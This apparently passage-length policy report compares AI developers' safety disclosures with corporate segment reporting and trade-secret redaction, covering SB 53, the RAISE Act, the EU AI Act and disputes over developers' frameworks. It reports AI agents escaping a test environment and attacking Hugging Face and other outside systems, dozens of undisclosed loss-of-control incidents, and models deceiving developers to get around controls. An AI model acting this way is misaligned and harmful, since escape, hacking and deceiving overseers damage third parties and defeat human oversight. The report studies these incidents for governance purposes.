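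The table below shows what happens as the return to reporting rises. The changes in risk are small because they are averages over all tests, and few tests lead to a warning.

| Return to reporting | Advanced labs report | Other labs report | Rival accelerates after a warning | Change in accident risk, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (no outside reward) | 3% | 5% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 2.475 (safest) | 11% | 18% | 38% | −0.039 |
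| 4 | 18% | 28% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 7 | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.077 |

In this model, voluntary warnings always lower the risk of an accident if labs get no outside reward for publishing them. Preparing a warning costs the lab money and may shrink its lead, and its only benefit is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it. The lab therefore publishes only if the warning makes an accident less likely after accounting for the rival's response. Because the same accident threatens everyone, the warning makes everyone else safer too.

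This reasoning fails if labs are rewarded for warnings, because a lab may then issue one that raises the risk. But without a reward, labs report very few of their findings, since they ignore the harm an accident would do to others. In the example, a modest reward therefore makes everyone safer, and warnings do net harm only when the return exceeds 4.95.

A regulator who checked only the warnings could easily miss the harm. At returns of both 2.475 and 4, exactly 60% of warnings come from advanced labs, and all the warnings are true. The regulator would see more warnings and no change in who sends them, but would not see that acceleration after each warning rose from 38% to 61%.

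Publicity can be a reward, just as a subsidy can. OpenAI's chief executive called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos "fear-based marketing". If the warning helped Anthropic win customers, its decision to warn is weaker evidence that the warning reduced risk. The publicity may also have hurt Anthropic. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) noted that OpenAI released a cybersecurity model of similar ability in June with much less political pushback.

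### Adding a confidential channel

Now suppose the lab can instead send its finding to defenders without the rival seeing it. In Ding's example, this confidential channel reaches fewer defenders, so it lowers accident risk by 2 points instead of 3. The lab's return is 3.75, compared with 4 for a public warning.

An advanced lab will now publish its warning only if the extra 0.25 is at least as large as its expected loss from acceleration, 3x, where x is the probability that the rival accelerates. So x can be at most about 8%. If x were higher, every advanced lab would report confidentially and only other labs would warn publicly, so the rival would have no reason to accelerate.

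Labs also report more, because warnings now harm them less. Advanced labs report 31% of dangerous findings, either publicly or confidentially, and other labs report 33%. Accident risk falls by 0.159 points, more than six times the 0.024-point fall without the confidential channel. Most of the improvement comes from public warnings, which now lead rivals to speed up much less. The confidential reports themselves account for only 0.029 points.

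But this large gain depends on the outside reward, which makes up 3.25 of the return of 4 and which the lab also gets for a confidential report. Without any reward, labs have hardly any reason to use the confidential channel, so it achieves little. The same formulas then give a fall of 0.024 points with the channel and 0.020 without it.

### If publication were compulsory

A lab that must publish every dangerous finding cannot withhold one to protect its lead. In the example, 70% of warnings would then come from advanced labs, above the 60% threshold, so the rival would always accelerate. Since a fifth of tests find a danger and each published finding adds 1 point of risk, the overall risk would rise by 0.2 points. If the law instead required confidential reports, and none leaked, the risk would fall by 0.4 points.

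This argument against compulsory publication depends on how much risk acceleration adds. If it added 2 points instead of 4, publishing everything would lower the overall risk by 0.2 points, even though the rival always accelerated. The calculation also assumes that labs run the same tests under either law, but they may test less if they have to publish the results, as in the Matthews and Postlewaite model.

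### How realistic is the model?

Nobody has measured how much a safety warning speeds up a competitor or how much the extra speed raises the risk. Ding chose the numbers to illustrate the argument, so the 61% and 8% are not forecasts. The finding that larger rewards bring both more warnings and more acceleration is more robust, because it holds for many other distributions of reporting costs.

The model assumes that the rival can still catch up. If the lead were too large to close, news of it would discourage the rival, and advanced labs would be more eager to warn than less advanced ones. A warning would then both protect people and slow the race. Anthropic's lead does not seem to have been that large. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), sceptics have observed that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests.

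A real developer has several rivals, so a warning has more chances to speed one up. But the model also assumes that the rival has room to work faster. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only six weeks after GPT-5.4, and a warning will not do much to speed up a company that is already working about as fast as it can.

The assumption of a shared accident matters most for the reassuring result about unrewarded warnings. If a warning protects the lab's own customers while the rival's haste endangers bystanders, the lab may issue it even though it raises the total risk. Ding acknowledges this limitation, which is serious if AI mainly endangers bystanders.

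The Mythos case also differs from the theoretical model because Anthropic revealed Mythos's capabilities directly. It published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, added an outside assessment, describing Mythos as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. A competitor that has test scores does not need to guess from the warning how advanced the lab is. Anthropic could have given away less by leaving the scores out, although the theoretical model implies that competitors would still have learned something from the warning alone.

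Even a clear reaction from a competitor would not necessarily be dangerous. OpenAI may have lowered the risk when it gave vetted defenders a better security tool. To test the model, researchers would have to separate defensive steps like this from rushed work on more capable AI systems, and compare both with what the competitor had already planned.

### Should defenders hear before the public?

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers report dangerous capabilities to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would pass serious reports to the agencies and companies best placed to respond, giving them as much time as possible before the public found out.

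One of their scenarios closely resembles the Mythos case. A developer discovers before release that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. Government agencies use the model to find the flaws so they can be fixed. When an adversary builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve little. In the Mythos case, a second developer nearly matched Mythos Preview within about a month, so defenders may get much less time than the scenario allows.

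*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving different readers different information. Only governments would see details of how a developer trains its models. Evidence of dangerous capabilities would also go to independent experts and to other developers that share their own findings.

This would protect trade secrets, but in Ding's model the dangerous finding itself prompts the rival to accelerate. Kolt and colleagues suggest removing developers' names from some reports, though they accept that readers might guess who wrote them. With so few frontier developers, a rival would learn even from an anonymous report that somebody was ahead. The coordinator that O'Brien and colleagues propose could cause a similar leak, because AI companies are among the defenders it would inform.

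Such leaks may be unavoidable when the defenders are also competitors. Google, which makes Chrome, was one of Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing, and Anthropic could hardly have helped fix every major web browser without telling Google. Reports can also leak by accident, as Anthropic's draft announcement did. An office that held every developer's most alarming results would be an obvious target for spies.

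Confidentiality also harms the public in ways that Ding's measure of accident risk leaves out. People cannot protect themselves from a danger they have not heard about, or press for laws against it. They also cannot tell whether officials acted on a report. A developer could use a confidential channel to keep an embarrassing failure out of the news.

How much the public loses when information is withheld depends on what people could do with it. Details of an unpatched flaw mostly help attackers, whereas people who learn that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice can stop relying on it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls for "transparent and tiered disclosure", which could address this difference by giving some readers more detail than others.

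Confidentiality can also be temporary. Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash with the full document no later than 135 days after Anthropic notified the affected software maker. A similar delay for findings about a model's capabilities would make them less valuable to competitors, who might have caught up by then, and the public could still check what the developer had known. But if the danger were already spreading, the delay would leave people uninformed for a long time.

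Ding suggests that an oversight body or outside evaluator hold confidential records of all required tests and compare them with the warnings developers publish. The comparison would show which kinds of results developers withhold, just as the Census records showed which kinds of segments companies merged.

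## What do the new AI disclosure laws require, and what have they changed?

On January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 became the first American state law to require frontier AI developers to report on catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law, SB 315, will apply from 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act has covered these developers since August 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed a code of practice that explains how to comply with it. This table draws mainly on a comparison by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models:

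| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits a year later | August 2, 2025; enforcement since August 2, 2026 |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Over 10^26 training operations and $500 million in annual revenue | As in California | As in California | Over 10^25 training operations, with exceptions |
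| What they publish | Safety framework; report on each new model | The same, with a more detailed framework | The same, plus a redacted yearly audit | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| What they send to officials | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | Much as in California | Much as in California | Full framework and model reports; incident reports |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
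| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | Similar to California's | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three states also require a developer to alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also requires that the harm result from a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The European code also covers harmful manipulation.

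New York's governor approved the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it (Davis Polk, *New York joins California*). The amendment brought the act closer to California's SB 53, partly by defining large developers by revenue instead of computing power (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so New York's requirements may become more specific than California's.

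Illinois is the first state to require a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor will check whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework, but not whether its models are safe. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law (Latham & Watkins, 2026, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

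### What the public sees and what officials see

In California, a large developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information counts as a transparency report, so a developer that already published thorough cards did not have to change much.

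Two kinds of report go to California's Office of Emergency Services instead. One covers critical safety incidents. The other summarises the developer's assessments of risk from using its models internally, normally every three months. Both are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the office will publish a yearly account of the incidents it has reviewed, but it must anonymise and combine the information, so the public will see something like the "all other" category in segment reporting.

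The European code gives officials much more information. Before selling a model in the EU, a signatory must send the European AI Office a report on the model's architecture and capabilities, its risks, and why the developer considers those risks acceptable. The public gets a summary only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

When a new model is released, California's officials routinely receive the same summary as everyone else, while Europe's officials receive a full report that the public may never see. The European reports are more like the Census records that helped researchers understand merged segments. They are useful only if someone at the AI Office has the time and expertise to compare them with what developers say in public.

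### What developers still decide

The laws set the broad risk categories, but developers make most of the finer decisions. SB 53's main points of discretion have fairly close counterparts in accounting:

| Decision | What SB 53 leaves to the developer | Counterpart in segment reporting |
|---|---|---|
| When is a model dangerous? | It sets its own capability thresholds | Management chooses how to measure segment profit |
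| Does a changed model need a new report? | Its framework explains how it decides | Management's internal reports shape what counts as an operating segment |
| Is an event a reportable incident? | It judges whether deception by a model "materially increased" catastrophic risk | Management judges whether businesses are similar enough to merge |
| What should it report about internal use? | It summarises "any assessment" it has made | Many figures are due only if the chief operating decision maker receives them |

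Because the requirement covers "any" assessment, a developer that has made no assessment of internal use has nothing to summarise. The developer must still describe in its framework how it manages risk from internal use, and must then follow the framework, but it writes that description itself. It can also replace the three-month schedule with another "reasonable schedule" of its own.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the Californian and European requirements, shows how a developer can use this freedom. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", to models it uses internally. Every six months, OpenAI will consider whether to update the European reports on its most capable models. It will treat an update as unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. When releases are six weeks apart, as GPT-5.4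 and GPT-5.5 were, that exception covers most of the time between them.

When a developer both sets its thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them, the thresholds can also affect its conclusions. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing a threshold could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors kept going. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions. Still, a law that makes such thresholds binding could increase the pressure or lead developers to write weaker thresholds.

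Under SB 53, a developer can change its framework at any time, but it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. The segment rules normally require a company that regroups its segments to restate earlier years. SB 53 does not require a developer to reassess older models under its new thresholds, so readers may be unable to tell whether a lower risk rating comes from a safer model or an easier test.

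There is a reasonable case for giving developers this much discretion. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Under the "trust but verify" approach, companies design their own precautions because they have much of the expertise, and government bodies verify their claims. But the study treats some basic questions as open, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed a framework should be. California therefore still has to build much of the system for verifying companies' claims.

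### More documents, and two sets of rules

After SFAS 131, American companies reported more segments, but they often left out figures that were due only if the chief operating decision maker looked at them. If AI developers respond similarly, we should see more documents, compliance in form, detail kept where the law does not require it, and arguments over definitions. Here is how some of their reporting before January 2026 compares with what followed:

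| Developer | Before | Since |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework; no system card for GPT-4.1 | Second framework added in May; cards for GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy with a pledge to pause; second framework added just before SB 53 took effect | Pledge to pause dropped in February; detailed system cards and risk reports |
| Google | Model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks late | Card for Gemini 3.1 Pro at release, but a disputed update a week earlier |

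Developers are publishing more documents, but California's SB 53 explains only part of the increase. They were also preparing for European enforcement, and twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, before SB 53 applied. OpenAI has published system cards for its main models more consistently than in 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without one, but GPT-4.1 was a less important release than GPT-6 Astra.

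Anthropic and OpenAI each have a second framework for legal compliance, separate from their main safety policies. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher writes that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 instead of using its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher calls the new framework much thinner and says its risk tiers have no binding safeguards attached. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns for stricter rules, but the existence of two documents is not in dispute. OpenAI says that its new framework meets "baseline legal requirements", while its older Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go further.

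In accounting, the management approach was supposed to prevent this by tying public segments to the reports that top managers use. SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes, but it doesn't require the developer to rely on that framework more than any other when deciding whether to release a model.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for keeping two documents. The Preparedness Framework is partly a research document, uses its own definitions of risk, and does not depend on legal thresholds for computing power. A company would also be unwise to turn every experimental idea into a promise that could cost it $1 million to break. But if developers put their strongest commitments in the voluntary document, the law mainly enforces the weaker ones.

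SB 53 still partly covers the voluntary documents, because it forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Anthropic would therefore risk a penalty for lying in a system card based on its voluntary policy, but not necessarily for abandoning a promise in that policy. Even if the pledge to pause had been in the framework that SB 53 requires, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing a justification.

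### Arguments over what the frameworks mean

The first public dispute over SB 53 began within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

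OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It said the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It also said it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

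A second dispute concerned the framework OpenAI published in May. It describes three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. For example, a model in the middle tier for loss of control does complex work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection. A model in the top tier outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and can work on its own for long periods. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra did not place the models in any of these tiers. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations of SB 53 during the year. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

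The framework's wording gives OpenAI some defences. OpenAI promises to use the tiers "where appropriate and practicable", calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", and sets out no tiers for harmful manipulation, which SB 53 does not cover. But SB 53 requires a developer to publish a summary of the assessments it makes under its framework. OpenAI should therefore have summarised any rating it gave the models for loss of control. If it gave none, it would have to explain why rating its most capable model was not appropriate or practicable.

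OpenAI disclosed that it had rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest rating in its Preparedness Framework, so the missing tiers don't look like a general attempt to make the model seem safe. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control, so readers would naturally look for that assessment under the second framework. Loss of control was also the risk that mattered most to the public after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company in July.

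Google's dispute was about the reporting unit, or what a report has to cover. On February 12, it released an update to Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The update scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing risk evaluations applied, and later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card. Gallagher infers that the update had already been running on the new model. If so, the public used the new model for a week without the report that should have come with it.

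xAI had used a similar argument before SB 53 applied. A week after publishing its 50% limit on lying in the MASK test, it released a programming model that scored 71.9%, on the grounds that the limit was not meant for programming models. A later general-purpose model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. That may be a coincidence, but accountants would recognise a result that lands just inside a limit the company set for itself.

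### Why the biggest incident was not reportable

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California concluded the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

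- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Nobody was reported hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Only the deception category could plausibly have applied, and it excludes behaviour in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. Legislators surely hoped to hear about events such as an attack by hundreds of agents on a real company, but most of the definition depends on harm that has already happened, which makes it a poor way to learn from near misses.

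The European rules have a similar problem. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the duty to report depends on one definition whose scope is uncertain. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks this legal uncertainty may partly explain OpenAI's handling of the incidents.

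Developers keep broader records internally. OpenAI's internal response plan covers many kinds of safety incident, and staff decide which ones the law requires OpenAI to report. A rule modelled on the management approach would start from the internal list of incidents. California's investigators seem to have obtained something like that list. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

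If the figures are right, the public had heard about no more than a third of the incidents. The figures do not show why OpenAI left out the rest, which could have been trivial, repetitive, still under investigation or embarrassing. Researchers similarly could not tell why companies merged segments until they could examine the hidden results. The state can now do this for one company by comparing the disclosed incidents with the undisclosed ones.

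SB 53's deadline also runs from the day the developer discovers an incident. A developer that monitors its models badly will discover fewer incidents and have fewer to report. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of the escape for weeks, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. LaRoche (2026) writes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws do not specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence the developer must keep. The European code does require signatories to analyze the root cause and to keep their records for at least five years.

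Employees could fill some of these gaps. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities. According to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), late amendments narrowed this group. California law still protects other employees who report a violation of the law, but an attack that the developer had no duty to report might not involve a violation.

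### California's suit and Europe's first cases

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, after announcing an investigation in September. Fifteen states had already demanded more openness about the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53.

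California's main argument about disclosure is that OpenAI told the public it tested dangerous models under strict control when it did not. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the Attorney General calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found, and points to the technical and independent reports it has published since the hack.

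The older laws have some advantages for the state. They do not require 50 casualties or a breach of OpenAI's own framework. They also let the state ask a court to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up profits from the alleged violations, whereas SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty. The Unfair Competition Law's penalty is just $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents once for each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement to every user.

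Which law applies also affects what developers will want to publish. If a state can sue over a voluntary promise, moving detailed commitments out of the legally required framework protects a developer less than it may have hoped. But the risk of lawsuits could also lead a cautious developer to make fewer specific promises anywhere, much as it leads companies to write vague risk factors in their financial filings.

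SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for the largest developers. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about $33.2 billion, or $1 million about every 12 minutes. A European fine of 3% of revenue for those nine months alone would be about $1 billion. Europe has a much stronger deterrent, if the Commission is willing to use it.

On December 4, 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had broken into outside systems. An investigation would probably have to settle how far the AI Act applies before a model reaches the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and some of these break-ins happened while developers were testing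 experimental models.

### Could federal law replace the state laws?

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, meaning that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation around the time New York enacted the RAISE Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Congress had earlier rejected a ban on state AI regulation, and 36 state attorneys general opposed a later attempt to pre-empt state laws through a defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*.

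In 2026, more politicians came to accept that frontier models could be dangerous. In June, OpenAI published a proposal for federal rules, which Khan (2026) analyses in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, and two members of Congress, one from each party, circulated a draft Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thinks that, as written, its sweeping pre-emption of state laws would make it harmful overall. None of these efforts had displaced the state laws by November 2026, when California filed its suit.

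A single federal law could make reports easier to compare. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that American states and other countries still disagree on key definitions and on which developers to cover. But a federal law with looser definitions could give the public less information than it gets now.

### What the first year cannot settle

The number of incidents developers have reported under SB 53 is not yet public. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to begin its yearly summaries until January 2027, and those may not reveal which developers reported what. Singer and colleagues say California still needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, which suggests that a low number of reports would not be very reassuring. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January whether to change the definitions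 of a frontier model and a frontier developer.

It is also too early to know whether audits will help, because the Illinois requirement doesn't start until 2028. An auditor may correctly report that a developer followed its framework even if the framework requires little. No court has yet decided how far a developer can rely on ambiguity in a document it wrote itself.

The effect of SB 53 will be harder to measure than that of SFAS 131. Berger and Hann could compare figures for the same year under the old and new rules for 2,999 companies. SB 53's main duties fall on a handful of developers, none of which had to report on its 2025 models under the new law. Their models also became much more capable during 2026, and the Hugging Face attack put them under pressure to disclose more, so a longer system card in 2026 may have little to do with the law.

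## Do trade-secret exemptions protect secrets or hide bad news?

Segment rules make no exception for competitive harm, but the American rules on contracts do. A listed company must file its material contracts with the SEC, apart from those it signs in the ordinary course of business. The company can black out any part of a filed contract that competitors could use. The SEC's *Division of Corporation Finance Staff Legal Bulletin No. 1 (with Addendum)* gives pricing terms, technical specifications and milestone payments as typical examples.

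Investors can see a redaction, but they may not know that a business exists if the company has merged its results into another segment. When they see a redaction, they know the company has the information and chose to hide it, so they have more reason to suspect bad news. But the exemption also lets every company give a respectable explanation, that it is protecting trade secrets.

### How a company blacks out a contract

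Until 2019, a company that wanted to redact a contract had to ask the SEC first. If the SEC agreed, it issued a confidential treatment order, and nobody could get the hidden text through a freedom of information request while the order lasted.

To redact information from an SEC filing, a company must show that disclosure threatens competitive harm and that the information is legally immaterial, meaning unimportant to investors. Thompson, Urcan and Yoon (2022) call these two tests "inherently contradictory" in *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?* Suppose a battery maker agrees to sell a carmaker batteries at $80 each. A competitor would want to know the price so that it could offer $78, and an investor would want to know it to estimate the battery maker's profit.

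Since April 2, 2019, companies have been able to redact contracts without the SEC's advance approval. They judge for themselves whether their redactions pass the tests, although the SEC can still question them afterwards.

### Who redacts, and what it costs them

In *Redacted Disclosure*, Verrecchia and Weber (2006) found that companies were more likely to redact if they were in a competitive industry or making losses, and less likely when they were issuing long-term debt. The higher likelihood in competitive industries suggests that companies were protecting secrets. Loss-making companies could have been hiding bad news or protecting secrets, since a young drug company, for example, may have both heavy losses and a valuable formula.

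Redaction also made the companies' shares harder to trade. A dealer who buys a share at $9.95 and sells it at $10.05 will widen that gap if other traders seem to know more than the dealer does. Verrecchia and Weber found that the part of the gap due to this concern grew when companies redacted. Trading volume fell, and so did the number of shares that investors could trade without moving the price.

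Redaction has a more visible cost for companies selling shares to the public for the first time. *Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering* (Boone, 2016) summarises a study by Boone, Ioannis Floros and Shane Johnson of 2,199 American companies that listed between 1996 and 2011. About 40% had redacted at least one contract. These companies tended to be younger, spend more on research, have venture capital backing and face more competition.

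The average company's shares rose about 21% on the first day of trading. Redaction added about seven percentage points to this rise, after the researchers adjusted for other known influences. A large first-day rise means the company sold its shares too cheaply. In a $100 million share sale, seven points would shift $7 million from the company and its earlier owners to the new investors.

The redacted information seems to have been worth protecting. Over the three years after listing, companies that had redacted contracts were more profitable than others in their industries, and their sales grew faster. Their insiders also sold shares more slowly, which would be unlikely if they knew of bad news that investors didn't. But these are averages, and around 880 companies redacted something, so quite a few could have been hiding problems.

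### Redactions that came before poor results

To look for those companies, Dichu Bao, Yongtae Kim and Lixin Su needed to know when managers had unpublished bad news. They used short selling as a sign of it, because short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price, often know about the same problems as managers. The researchers removed the part of short selling that other factors explained, and checked that the remainder predicted falling share prices, less buying by insiders and accounts that companies later had to revise downwards.

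*Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that companies asked to redact more in the quarter after a measure of bad news was high. The link was stronger where lawsuits were less likely, the chief executive had stronger share-based incentives, and institutional investors monitored the company less. All three patterns are consistent with managers hiding bad news for their own benefit.

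What happened afterwards also depended on when companies asked:

| When the company asked to redact | How it performed afterwards | Likely reason for redacting |
|---|---|---|
| Its managers probably had bad news | Worse profits and share returns | Hiding the bad news |
| Its managers probably had no bad news | Better profits and share returns | Protecting a secret |

This agrees with Boone's results, because a group of companies can do better on average even if some are concealing failures. The classification is still indirect, since short sellers can be wrong and a struggling company may have a secret it badly needs to protect. Bao and colleagues mention Tesla, which lost $955 million over two quarters in 2017 and made almost 3,000 redactions. That number is suspicious, but a carmaker starting to mass-produce a new model also has many prices and specifications to hide from competitors.

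All of these companies had to ask the SEC first, so advance approval did not stop managers from hiding bad news, though it may have discouraged some. Thompson and colleagues found that companies redacted more often after the 2019 change, and that the extra insider trading that follows redacted contracts grew. This suggests that some of the hidden text mattered to investors, but it doesn't show that the text was unfavourable, since insiders can profit from good news too. Share prices also took longer to absorb information after a redacted contract than after an unredacted one, but the 2019 change made no clear difference to this delay.

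Companies may redact more now partly because it is easier. A company that would once have published a mildly sensitive price rather than apply for permission to redact it can now black it out without applying. The rise in redactions is therefore weak evidence of a rise in concealment.

### When courts made secrets safer

A better way to test whether fear of competitors causes secrecy is to study a change that affects how much disclosure would harm a firm but leaves managers' other motives alone. American trade-secret law provides such changes, which took effect at different times in different states.

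From the 1970s, some state courts adopted the "inevitable disclosure doctrine", which lets an employer stop an employee from joining another company if the employee could hardly do the new job without revealing trade secrets. Hiring a competitor's staff is one of the best ways to learn its secrets. Liandong Zhang, who studied the doctrine with Yinghua Li and Yupeng Lin, told Tan, a writer for Singapore Management University, that competitors that lose this source rely more on what a company publishes. Publishing a secret therefore does the company more harm than before.

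*Trade Secrets Law and Corporate Disclosure* examines whether companies named their major customers. It uses this item because a company certainly knows who its customers are, and their names are more useful to competitors than to anyone else. The paper compares companies in states with the doctrine to companies in states without it, just as Zhou's study of lobbying used companies that kept their old segments as a comparison group.

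Managers in an adopting state did not have more failures to hide just because a court ruled on an employment dispute that didn't involve them, so embarrassment is an unlikely explanation. The comparison could still be misleading if something else changed in the adopting states at the same time. But the courts ruled in different years, so the same coincidence would have to happen repeatedly.

The study covered more than 28,000 company-years between 1994 and 2010. Companies named fewer customers after their state's courts adopted the doctrine. The effect was stronger in industries where new competitors were more likely to enter, and among companies that depended less on outside finance and so had less need to please investors.

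*The Effect of Trade Secrets Law on Stock Price Synchronicity* (2021) used the same court decisions and found less proprietary information in companies' annual reports afterwards. But *The effect of trade secrets protection on disclosure of forward‐looking financial information* argues that the doctrine makes profit forecasts safer to publish. Competitors may learn from a forecast that demand will be strong, but they will find it harder to act on this if they cannot also get the company's designs and plans.

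Glaeser (2018), in *The Effects of Proprietary Information on Corporate Disclosure and Transparency*, studied the effects of another legal change that states adopted at different times, the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. Companies that came to rely more on trade secrets published less proprietary information and more information of other kinds, but became less transparent overall. If AI developers behave similarly, their system cards could get longer even as they remove the details that outside experts most want.

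These experiments make it hard to dismiss proprietary costs as a mere excuse. But they measure how companies behave on average, so they are weak evidence about any particular redaction.

### What the AI safety bills exempted

In September 2025, California, New York, Michigan and Illinois all had bills that would require AI developers to publish their safety frameworks. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) compared the drafts and found that all four would let a developer redact text to protect trade secrets, public safety, national security or cybersecurity. The developer would have to describe and justify each redaction as far as possible without revealing the redacted text, but none of the drafts set a standard for the justification.

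The drafts differed in who could look behind the redactions:

| Draft bill | Officials who could ask for the full text | Yearly outside audit |
|---|---|---|
| California | None | No |
| New York | Attorney General and Division of Homeland Security | No |
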